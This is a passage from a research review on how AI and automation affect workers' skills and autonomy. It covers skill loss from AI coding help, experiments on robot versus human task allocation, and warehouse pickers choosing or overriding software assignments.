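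Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

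Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| What the programmer did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
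| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers in the top three rows learned about as much as people without AI, or more. Those who handed everything over to the AI finished about three and a half minutes faster than the group without it. The groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have both asked more questions and remembered more of the answers. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

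The trial shows that access to AI reduced what participants learned in an hour. It can't show whether they would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work, and they had little reason to learn it, since they received a flat fee and never needed it again. However, coding agents now do far more of the work than the trial's chatbot did, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using them.

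*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found a smaller effect. In it, 585 people solved fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 11, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had been given the AI solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand, so the difference isn't simply due to weaker people asking for answers. Because adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, the experiment probably measured missed practice and a reduced willingness to try.

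Longer studies report more encouraging results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good, perhaps because AI had taught some of them and done the work for others. Yao also reports that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they ever had it, though they also had more experience by then. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study compared only six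 doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

Differences in what the learner still has to do may explain some of the conflict between these results. A box around a polyp shows a trainee where to look, but she still has to examine the polyp and decide what it is. A finished program can leave a novice with nothing to do. The seniors in the patent experiment already knew enough to judge a draft, so they could learn from the AI's good ideas and discard the bad ones.

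### Whether a lost skill matters if the machine is reliable

Few people regret that they can no longer do long division, and one could argue that they won't regret losing their skill at route planning, radio navigation or even spotting adenomas once machines do these reliably. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does well and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

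Some arithmetic shows when the argument from reliability works. Suppose an AI raises detection by g percentage points when it is on and lowers doctors' unaided detection by h points when it is off. If it is off for a share q of colonoscopies, the hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as

(1 − q)g > qh

Budzyń and colleagues cite a gain of 8.1 points from 20 randomised trials. If the hospital gains that much with the AI on and loses six points with it off, it benefits overall unless the AI is off more than 57% of the time, so even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting.

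The weak point is g, the gain from AI. It should compare doctors using AI with the same doctors before they ever had it, but the trials compared colonoscopies with and without AI during the same period. If AI had already made the doctors worse at working without it, the trials overstate the gain. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was three percentage points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If that difference were real, and not due to different patients, the hospital would have a lower detection rate than before, even if the AI were always available.

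The argument also does not distinguish between the skills people need for taking over from the machine, for judging what it produces and for their own careers.

Taking over matters where the work cannot stop, as in flight, so it is a poor reason to keep warehouse pickers in practice.

Judging the machine's output matters as long as the machine makes mistakes that nothing else catches. In the earlier veto calculation, the supervisor's checks reduced errors only if the system erred more than about 7.7% of the time. If her skill fades until she catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%, that threshold rises to about 14%. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial are therefore more worrying than the overall average. An employer could reasonably replace her with an automatic check if the check is better than she is, but somebody still has to know enough to tell whether it is.

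A worker's career depends on skill however reliable the machine is. A more reliable machine makes her easier to replace, because the employer has less need of anyone who can work without it. If she loses skill, the harm falls on her, so the employer has little reason to consider it. She may gain other skills instead. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. Developers also reported learning new skills, but they were not tested without AI. A developer can at least list experience directing AI agents on her CV, while a warehouse picker who has learned to obey a scanner has learned little that another employer would pay for.

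### Scheduled manual practice and other remedies

To counter fading skills, Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, in flight, in training or on computer-based simulators. Their results suggest that what pilots practise matters more than how long they practise. Most of the pilots already flew at times with the autopilot off, but they left on the display that showed them how to steer, so they practised controlling the aircraft by hand but not the skills that had faded. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

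Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods in which doctors work without AI. The Polish centres were already doing something like this by accident, since 47% of their colonoscopies after the AI arrived were done without it. If the AI caused the fall in detection, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent the fall. If it didn't, there was no loss for the proposed periods to prevent, so the Polish results don't support the proposal in either case, although there was no decline at the Japanese hospital, where doctors also alternated. Practising without AI on real patients also means that, wherever the AI helps, some patients get a worse examination for the sake of the doctor's skill, which practising on a simulator avoids.

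A cheaper proposal in the same letter is to audit performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that records only its overall detection rate would not notice its doctors getting worse at working without AI until the system failed. It should start recording before it installs the AI, because it can't measure its doctors' original skill after they have started using it.

Novices need something different, because they have no skill to maintain. The best evidence is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, which Yao summarises. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades in practice but 17% worse grades in an exam without it. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were no worse. The experimenters decided who got which version, so the result, unlike the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial, does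 not depend on students choosing a good way to learn.

Employers can also test people without AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and inferred AI use from their practice records, for example from how often their first attempt was correct. Among ordinary users, those who showed signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly. There was no clear slowdown among those who had qualified for in-person contests that ban AI. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. The records can't prove this because they don't show who used AI, but they suggest that good work done with AI is poor evidence of what someone can do without it.

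A new warehouse picker could get manual practice by planning her own route for the first hour of each shift and then comparing it with the software's. At worst, some orders would take a few minutes longer. She would learn little this way, however, in a warehouse that stores goods wherever there is space.

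## Laboratory experiments on who assigns the work

A picker who plans her own route may stay in practice, but she may not want the extra work. Several experiments have tested whether people prefer to assign tasks themselves or let a machine do it. These experiments change only who assigns the work and keep the work itself nearly the same.

### A robot that allocates the tasks

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), reports the best-known experiment. Each participant worked in a team with a robot and a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters. The team assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Someone had to fetch each kit, which meant checking its contents at an inspection station and carrying it over, and then someone had to build it. The participant and the assistant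 could do both jobs, but the robot could only fetch, and took two minutes each time. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had ten minutes to finish each kit after someone began fetching it.

The researchers recruited 24 participants, with an average age of 27, around a university campus. Each worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant decided who would do each of the 16 fetching and building tasks. In another, the participant chose only her own tasks and the robot divided the rest. In the third, the robot allocated everything. In all three, the robot decided the sequence of tasks and told each worker when to start.

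Allocating the tasks was hard. Any of three workers could fetch each kit and either of two could build it, which gives nearly 1.7 million possible allocations. The robot used a scheduling program that looked for the allocation with the smallest value of

max over workers w of Σ C(w, s)

where C(w, s) is the time worker w needs for task s, and the sum covers the tasks assigned to that worker. In other words, it tried to lighten the load of the busiest worker. These were the average times in seconds:

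| | Participant allocated everything | Participant chose her own tasks | Robot allocated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Both together | 897 | 672 | 550 |

Most of the time the robot saved was planning time. Participants planned only once under each arrangement, so they might have become much quicker with practice.

Gombolay and colleagues expected people to like partial control best, full control next and no control least. Instead, participants most wanted to work with the robot again when it allocated all the work, and least when they had to allocate it all themselves. On seven of the 21 questions they answered after each trial, including whether the team collaborated well, they gave more favourable answers when the robot had full control than when they shared it. They did not favour shared control on any question. The researchers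 report which differences were statistically significant but not the average ratings, so it is hard to tell how strong the preference was.

The results also depend on the questions, which covered the robot, the team's performance and whether each member was necessary, but not whether participants felt free to make decisions or would want such a job. A person can think highly of a robot that plans well and still dislike having it plan her day. One participant who preferred full control found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another, who preferred the robot, called planning for three workers "a headache". A few suggested that the robot should assign tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

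Participants who had a say also gave themselves 11 or 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues suspect the cause is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how long other people's will. If pickers do the same, a warehouse that lets them choose how much work to take on should set an upper limit.

### The same software behind a human planner

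To see whether people would give up control to anyone who planned well, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 participants and a human co-leader in place of the robot. The co-leader pretended to work out schedules with pen and paper, while an experimenter secretly ran the same scheduling program. The co-leader also fetched kits at the robot's slow pace, which the experimenters explained as an extra check on the parts.

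Participants who worked with a human co-leader felt more understood, respected and appreciated by their co-leader than those who worked with the robot. But who allocated the tasks made less difference to them. Answers to nine of the 21 questions differed significantly between the arrangements in the robot group, compared with only two in the human group. Those two were whether the participant was satisfied with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. Participants' willingness to work with the human again did not differ significantly between the arrangements.

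Gombolay and colleagues conclude that authority over the schedule improves people's opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a person. The evidence for this is weaker than their statistics suggest. They paired every participant in one experiment with every participant in the other and compared how much their ratings varied, which gives 576 pairs from only 48 people. Several of their test statistics are too large for 48 independent observations, so they seem to have treated the pairs as independent. The simpler comparison, nine questions against two, also favors their conclusion.

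The paper recommends giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating teams. That recommendation is too broad, because the experiment's alternative to robot control was five minutes of difficult scheduling. Choosing among three orders on a screen takes a few seconds, so the result is only weak evidence against the menu design.

### Experiments in which people preferred to decide

A larger experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Human–robot interaction* (Tausch, Peifer and colleagues, 2022), 87 people manufactured goods with a robot. Either a support system allocated the tasks, the system proposed an allocation that the participant could revise, or the participant allocated them. People who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy, more control over the process and more mental effort. People still preferred to make the allocation or be able to change it, and they appeared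 less satisfied with the process when they had no influence. When the system was involved, satisfaction depended on how much they trusted it. *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tausch, 2021) describes the effects across this experiment and an earlier online one as medium to large.

Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Tausch and colleagues asked about the allocation process and people's autonomy, while Gombolay and colleagues asked mostly about the robot and the team. Dividing work with one robot is also probably easier than scheduling three workers who share stations. The option to revise the system's proposal resembles what some of Gombolay's participants had asked for, and it spares people most of the planning while leaving them the decision.

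People may also care about which part of the work they keep. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes an experiment on a physical task that involved controlling both position and force. Either the person or the robot could control each:

| Who controlled position | Who controlled force | How satisfying (−2 to 2) | Person's sense of autonomy (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Robot | 0.94 | 18.5 |
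| Robot | Robot | 0.52 | 4.5 |
| Robot | Person | −0.62 | 6.5 |

People disliked supplying the force while the robot decided where it went. They were significantly more satisfied when the robot controlled both, although they felt no more autonomous. The gap between the top two rows could have been due to chance. People's dislike of that arrangement raises doubts about the scanner design, in which software decides where to go and the picker does the physical work, and it fits Bainbridge's objection to such jobs. But the experiment used a short physical task, and a picker who walks to a shelf has more freedom of movement than someone sharing control of one motion with a robot.

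### Leading or following a robot in a warehouse

In some warehouses, a person picks goods from the shelves and a wheeled robot carries them. The person can lead the robot to the next location or follow it there. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster (2023), in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers*, studied both arrangements in a real-effort experiment, in which participants did actual picking work. Introducing the robot increased job satisfaction in both cases, but more when people followed. Following also raised pickers' self-esteem. Their confidence in working with robots rose whether they led or followed.

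The designs rank differently on output. Hosseini (2024) reports that in Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster's *In Control or under Control?* (2021), pickers were more productive when they led and more accurate when they followed. De Koster and Roy's *Harvard Business Review* article *Warehouse and logistics automation works better with human partners* (2024), as quoted in MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024), reports 8.3% higher productivity for leading.

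Pasparakis's doctoral thesis, *Leader-follower relationships in technologically advanced operations* (2023), presents performance and workers' experience as two studies, and describes the second only as expanding on the first. This doesn't make clear whether the findings that pickers worked faster as leaders and felt happier as followers came from the same sessions. If they didn't, they can't show that any individual picker traded satisfaction for speed.

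De Koster and Roy explain the productivity gain with self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. But leaders were less satisfied than followers, which suggests that motivation may not be the full explanation. A more mundane possibility is that the robot's speed limits followers, who cannot reach the shelf before it does. Followers might then make fewer mistakes because they have more time to check each item. An experiment with a robot fast enough never to delay the picker could distinguish between these explanations.

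An employer choosing between the two arrangements would have to weigh speed against errors. Suppose followers pick 100 items an hour and get 0.5% of them wrong, while leaders pick 108.3 and get 1.5% wrong (these error rates are invented). Leaders then make about 1.1 more errors an hour. Having people lead is worth it if correcting an error takes less time than about seven picks, but not if each error means a returned parcel and an angry customer.

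A picker who leads a robot by walking in front of it controls her pace and perhaps her path, but software may still choose every item she collects. In that case, she has no more authority over her next task than a picker who works from a scanner.

### Measured preferences and modelled menus

The menu design gives pickers a choice of tasks, but the effect of that choice depends on what the menu contains. De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting and integrating order picker preferences in the evaluation of job assignment*, combined an experiment with mathematical models to estimate how much the menu's contents matter. In the experiment, 165 people did real work while the researchers recorded their productivity and how much they appreciated each task ("task utility"). The models used these data to estimate what would happen in warehouses with different ways of assembling the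 menu.

| Measured with 165 people | Calculated with the models |
|---|---|
| How productive people were | Menus designed for productivity shorten total completion time by 8.4% |
| How much they appreciated the tasks | Menus designed around people's preferences raise average task utility by 6.8% |

Both calculated results are comparisons with traditional top-down assignment. They come from different menus, so an employer shouldn't expect to get both at once.

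A made-up example shows how a menu could save time. A tall picker needs 10 minutes for an order on the top shelves and 14 for a heavy one, while a strong picker needs 14 and 10. If a supervisor assigns the two orders at random, each takes 12 minutes on average. If each picker's menu steers her towards the order she is faster at, each takes 10. But if the tall picker hates ladders, a menu designed around her preferences may offer her the heavy order, which takes her 14 minutes.

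In this example, the gain comes from knowing who is good at what, and software with that knowledge could assign each picker the right order. Isolating the effect of choice would require modeling both a menu and top-down assignment with the same data on individual workers. The 8.4% figure is therefore better evidence that the content of a menu matters than that choosing makes anyone work faster. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* found that giving pickers in real warehouses more say left productivity stable.

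The 6.8% is also hard to interpret because it is an improvement on a scale of how much people appreciate tasks, which has no obvious equivalent in wages, sick days or resignations. The models also depend on the assumption that preferences measured in an experiment carry over to a job. Someone who enjoys a heavy order in a short session may not enjoy one at the end of a ten-hour shift.

### Why people might like ceding control

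Gombolay's participants preferred less planning effort. They liked the five-minute planning job least, the two-minute one more, and no planning best. But Tausch's participants preferred to allocate or revise the work even though allocating it took more mental effort. People will apparently accept some effort to have a say, so a designer should make the decision easier before taking it away from them. Researchers could test this by letting people practise allocating until it took only a few seconds, then asking again what they preferred.

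People might also cede control because the machine plans better. In Gombolay's experiment the robot's schedules were faster, and nobody tested a robot that planned badly, so the experiment can't show whether participants liked being directed or liked being on a team that worked well. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people may care more about the team's efficiency than about how much authority they have. The human co-leader provides a partial test, because his schedules came from the same program. If only good schedules mattered, participants should have cared as much about who allocated the work with him as they did with the robot. They seemed to care less, although the time lost by keeping control also differed between the two experiments.

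A competent partner can also make a person's own job less appealing, even if the person wants to work with it. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants rated how motivating their work would be with different AI teammates. They gave lower ratings when the AI was more competent and when it took more initiative. They expected their jobs to offer less variety, less chance to see a task through and fewer decisions of their own.

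Novelty could explain why handing authority to a robot impressed people more than handing it to a person, since few people had met a robot that could organise a team. Novelty could also have contributed to the higher job satisfaction that Pasparakis and colleagues found, since satisfaction rose whether people led the robot or followed it. Researchers could test this simply by bringing the same participants back every week for a few months.

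Finally, participants had little to lose. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were students and young professionals whose livelihoods were not threatened by robots. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people lose little by giving up authority if they know little or want the same outcome as whoever decides instead. Both conditions probably held in the Lego experiment. The participants were beginners, everyone wanted to finish quickly, and the scheduling program was designed to lighten the busiest worker's load. Participants therefore gained very little by keeping control, and doing so took five minutes of planning. An experienced warehouse picker knows more, and her employer's software may serve goals that conflict with hers, such as a higher pick rate. Experiments on students whose goals match the software's can't show whether she would hand over control as readily. Researchers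 could test this better by recruiting warehouse workers, or by paying participants in a way that sometimes made their interests conflict with the software's goals.

These explanations may apply to different people. In a small experiment reported in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), one participant liked being able to define the robot's work area because it made the robot more predictable. Another trusted the robot when it set the pace because it seemed to follow a strategy. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) describes a robot that continually estimates whether its partner would rather lead or follow, and gradually adjusts the division of tasks. This avoids imposing one arrangement on everyone, but the robot then decides how much authority the person gets. A setting that pickers can change themselves would be simpler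 and would leave that decision with them.

### From one session to years of work

Each participant in the Lego experiment attended a single 90-minute session. That is long enough for people to find scheduling tiresome, but too short for them to lose skills, get bored with taking instructions or see their targets go up. Such an experiment also cannot show whether anyone resigns. Pasparakis and colleagues measured job satisfaction and self-esteem because these affect whether workers intend to leave, but they are only indirect evidence of who actually leaves.

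*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared people who wrote their own personal goals with people for whom a language model wrote goals based on their reflections. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others. People with little confidence in their abilities lost the most sense of ownership when the model wrote their goals, and Chi and colleagues consider them the most likely to ask AI for help.

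Personal goals are voluntary, but a picker has to collect the next item even if she doesn't feel that the plan is hers. If she loses interest in the plan, her pick rate may hardly change. She is more likely to cut back on things her employer cannot easily require, such as reporting a wrong stock count or suggesting a better place for a popular product.

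## Field experiments with workers who can choose or override

Warehouse pickers have more at stake than students with Lego, and they do the work for much longer than 90 minutes. De Lombaert and colleagues tested the menu design on 18 permanent employees of a working warehouse. Each employee worked both with and without a choice of orders, so the comparison did not depend on two groups of pickers being equally fast.

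### Choosing the next order

In many warehouses, software assigns orders more or less at random after accounting for due dates. In the three-week trial, pickers could choose their next order, but only from a set the system offered.

The warehouse could have reduced bad matches without giving pickers a choice, for instance by having the software always send tall pickers to the top shelves. But *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* warns that pickers dislike repeatedly getting the same kind of product, and that the repetition may bore them or strain their bodies. With a menu, a tall picker can take top-shelf orders most of the time and choose something else when her shoulders ache.

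Pickers were more satisfied and motivated when they could choose. Their output, measured in order lines and pallets, stayed about the same. The researchers also collected physical measures such as heart rate. Some aspects of physical well-being seemed to improve, but the improvements were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. De Lombaert's doctoral thesis, *Warehousing with a human touch* (2025), lists lower perceived fatigue among the system's benefits, which seems a little strong on this evidence.

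*Comparative study* reports that the menu succeeded in two warehouse environments, one at a business and the other in a laboratory. *Involving order pickers in operational decisions*, by De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues, reports that the 165 people in the team's laboratory experiment were students with a background in logistics. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the menu would work at a second company.

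*Sustained Success or Fading Spark?* (De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues, 2025) assessed the menu over six months in a real warehouse and found that the early effects lasted, so novelty is a much less likely explanation for the pickers' satisfaction. However, all 18 pickers in the first trial were volunteers, and pickers who would rather not choose may not have signed up.

### What 18 pickers can show about productivity

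Output may have fallen slightly without the trial detecting it. In a trial like this, the margin of error on the average change in output is roughly

2.11 × s/√18 ≈ 0.5s

where s is the standard deviation of the change from one picker to another, and 2.11 is the multiplier that gives a 95% confidence interval for 18 people. Suppose s is 10% of normal output (an invented figure). The margin is then about five percentage points. Even if average output in the trial had not changed at all, the true effect could be anything from a 5% loss to a 5% gain. A warehouse with 100 pickers would have to hire about five more to make up for a 5% loss.

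The researchers would need about 100 pickers to shrink the margin to two points. Following the same 18 for longer would help only partly, because it would average out their good and bad weeks but couldn't show how other pickers would respond.

De Lombaert's thesis notes that warehouses struggle to keep good pickers, so an employer who loses 2% of output might still benefit overall if fewer people resign. The higher satisfaction gives some reason to expect fewer resignations, but it doesn't show that they fell.

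### Sharing out the heavy lifting

Pickers who choose orders from a menu can avoid strain, but they can also leave the heavy orders for others. Researchers at Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment study warehouses where an algorithm directs workers through headsets. In *When the manager is an algorithm* (2025), Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues report that this spreads lifting unevenly and raises the risk of back pain for those who lift the most. The researchers want the software to share out the heavy orders.

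Their redesign, called the "Ergorithm", scores each pallet from 0 to 1. Pallets of light goods stored far apart score below 0.5, and pallets of heavy goods stored close together score above it. The software alternates between the two kinds to keep the average at 0.5. A worker who has just filled a 0.7 pallet might get a 0.3 next, which means more walking but rests her back.

As of September 2025, the project had only preliminary results. When the team applied the redesign to logistics data, it spread lifting more evenly than current algorithms did, with no loss of productivity. Simulations also suggested that the redesign was feasible. Neither test could measure whether workers had less back pain. Employee influence was still mostly at the planning stage. The team had held focus groups with managers and workers, and was considering how the software could account for each worker's preferences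 and abilities.

The workers in the focus groups liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were bad, because they were thinking mainly of their targets while the researchers were thinking of physical strain. A worker whose pick rate goes on her record might well prefer a heavy pallet that she can finish quickly. If employers give workers influence over the algorithm but leave the targets unchanged, workers may use that influence to meet their targets even if it hurts their backs.

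### Who pickers think is assigning the work

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied pickers in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba for 15 days. A person handed half of the pickers their lists of items. The other half scanned a bar code and received their lists from what appeared to be an algorithm. The same algorithm assigned the lists in both groups, and the person secretly followed it, according to WashU Olin Business School. The experiment therefore did not compare a person's assignments with an algorithm's, although it seems at first to favour taking assignment away from people.

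The pickers who thought an algorithm assigned their work rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked 16 to 18% more efficiently. The difference lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other pickers gave similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the productivity gains were largest among pickers more sensitive to fairness. Some lists have heavier items or longer walks than others, so a picker who gets a bad one may suspect a manager of favouritism but has less reason to suspect an algorithm.

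Bai and colleagues varied the stated source of the assignments but not the pickers' freedom to refuse them, so their result is compatible with De Lombaert's. A picker may prefer assignments from an algorithm to those from a foreman who has favourites, and still prefer choosing from a menu of assignments to either.

The experiment also does not show whether the algorithm made pickers work faster or the human distributor made them work more slowly. Before it began, pickers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so having a person hand out the lists was new to them too. A third group that kept using the pile could have settled this. The sample was only 50 workers, so the true effect could be much smaller than 16%.

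Most of the measurable gain went to Alibaba. The pickers earned an hourly wage, so those in the algorithm group did about a sixth more work for the same pay. In return, they got a process they considered fair. Publishing the rule that assigns the lists might give an employer some of the same effect without deceiving anyone.

### When an algorithm really replaces the manager

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that changed who actually assigned the work, whereas Bai and colleagues kept the assignments the same and changed only who seemed to make them. The experiment, run with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, covered 95 legal analysts and 1,405 cases. The analysts prepare penalties against firms, and a case expires if they take too long. Managers chose the cases for some analysts, and an algorithm chose them for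 others.

Analysts finished about 40% of their cases on time when managers chose the cases. When the algorithm chose them, the share was about five percentage points lower, and the gap widened as the backlog grew. Fines and appeals did not differ significantly, so analysts do not seem to have finished the manager-chosen cases faster by doing worse work.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the gap to what the managers knew. The managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had data on complexity and deadlines, but none on which analysts wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure. It was also at a disadvantage because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts. The algorithm spread the workload more evenly than the managers did, which may also have reduced output if fast analysts got fewer cases than they could handle.

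The researchers also tested a milder use of software. For randomly chosen cases, the analysts saw suggested completion dates, which they could ignore. These dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about four percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had selected.

The Peruvian result probably applies only weakly to order picking. Legal cases can differ far more than pick lists, so a warehouse manager has less to gain from knowing who is good at what. The experiment also tested managers' discretion, because neither group of analysts chose its own cases. It does show that Bai's result doesn't measure the quality of an algorithm's assignments, since an algorithm that people consider fair can still give work to the wrong people.

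### Packers who take a bigger box

Workers can also exercise judgement by departing from an instruction, invited or not. At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill the boxes well. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed them down.

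Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the software's solution. In an information deviation, the packer uses information the software lacks to find a better solution. For example, she might see that a padded coat will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the software's solution would work, but she can't or doesn't want to carry it out exactly. If eleven items fit only in one arrangement, she may give up and use a larger box.

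Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the software to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new one.

| Packages the new software targeted | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Share that packers moved to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
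| Average packing time | — | 4.5% shorter |

*New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the redesign could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The time saved across all packages must be less than 4.5%, because most packages did not need the adjustment. About four-fifths of the switching on targeted packages continued, so the software still did not account for many of the reasons for it.

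The packers presumably had fewer awkward packing problems to solve, and they could still change boxes. But a record of their departures from the system's choice of box doesn't show whether they were right. A packer who takes a larger box because she is in a hurry leaves the same record as one who takes it because the smaller box would tear. To tell these apart, somebody has to ask the packers or check the boxes.

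### Merchants who overrule stocking software

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and the merchants who chose the stock could overrule it. A merchant's mistake can fill a shelf with the wrong product for a year, whereas a packer's mistake about a box wastes some cardboard and a little time. The merchants rejected more than half of the software's recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

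To find out who was right, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in randomly selected stores and ignored them in others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The design is strong because the same product stayed on the shelf in one store and came off in another, so the difference in profit shows what the override was worth.

Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it by more than 23% on products that were new to the market, but most of the products were mature or in decline, and overrides lowered profitability on those.

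The software based its demand forecasts partly on a product's sales history, and new products have little or none. Merchants could also learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturers that also supply the retailer. Suppliers therefore learn which parts are failing before the retailer has sold many. In interviews, the researchers found that merchants and suppliers often talked about this. The trial did not vary what merchants knew, so this explanation is less certain than the profit figures. It does fit the pattern well, and it agrees with the veto calculation, in which overrides help most where the software makes the most errors.

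An employer who looked only at the total would have ended the overrides and lost the gain on new products. Allowing them only for new products would keep most of the benefit. George Mason University describes another option, in which merchants choose the products and the software assigns them to stores.

The retailer judged decisions by profit, but the owner of an old car may be glad that a merchant kept a slow-selling part on the shelf, even if removing it would have been more profitable.

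### Choosing, overriding and teaching the software

These experiments used human judgement at three different points:

| | What the person does | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited choice beforehand | Chooses among tasks the software offers | Pickers were more satisfied, with no measured fall in output | A poor menu makes the choice worthless |
| Override afterwards | Rejects a particular decision | Merchants raised profit on new products and lowered it on older ones | People also override when the software knows better |
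| Learning from overrides | Works as usual while designers adapt the software | Packers were 4.5% faster on targeted packages | The software may copy bad habits as well as good judgement |

Giving pickers a limited choice of orders limits how much time a bad choice can waste. If the software estimates how long each waiting order would take a picker and offers only those within one minute of the quickest, her choice adds at most a minute by that estimate. Everyone may pass over the same unpleasant order until it is urgent, so the software has to limit how often pickers can avoid it. The Danish scores could help, since the software could use them to offer lighter orders to someone who has just had a heavy one.

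An override has no such limit unless the employer sets one. It works even when every option the software offers is bad. If all three orders on the menu are in an aisle with a chemical spill, a picker needs to be able to refuse them all.

Choosing and overriding also make use of different knowledge. Choosing is useful when a worker knows something relevant about herself, such as that her knee hurts today, and she doesn't have to justify her choice. Overriding is useful when she has information about the world that the software lacks, such as the merchants' news from suppliers. An employer can reasonably ask the reason for an override, because that helps to separate information from a hunch.

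Software that learns from overrides can spread one worker's knowledge to everyone. If packers keep rejecting a box because it tears, the software can stop recommending it in every warehouse. But this doesn't by itself give workers authority, because the employer decides which overrides the software learns from and how it responds to them. Workers also have reason to hide shortcuts that could raise their targets, so an employer who wants honest overrides should promise not to use them to raise targets or discipline people.

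Adapting the software also removes some of the evidence needed to update it. Once it recommends the larger box, no packer tries the smaller one, so nobody finds out whether the smaller one has become the better choice, perhaps because a supplier changed its packaging. The software could avoid this by recommending the original box for a small random share of packages, as it did for the control group in Alibaba's experiment.

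Employers can also ask for workers' judgement before any disagreement arises. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports an experiment at a drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. Workers were generally reluctant to follow the advice, but less so when the algorithm included their own sales forecasts. This may be because the advice improved, or only because people trust a plan more when they have contributed to it. Workers who adopted the algorithm also tended not to use it on the busiest machines, so employers can't assume that software will have its full effect where it matters most.

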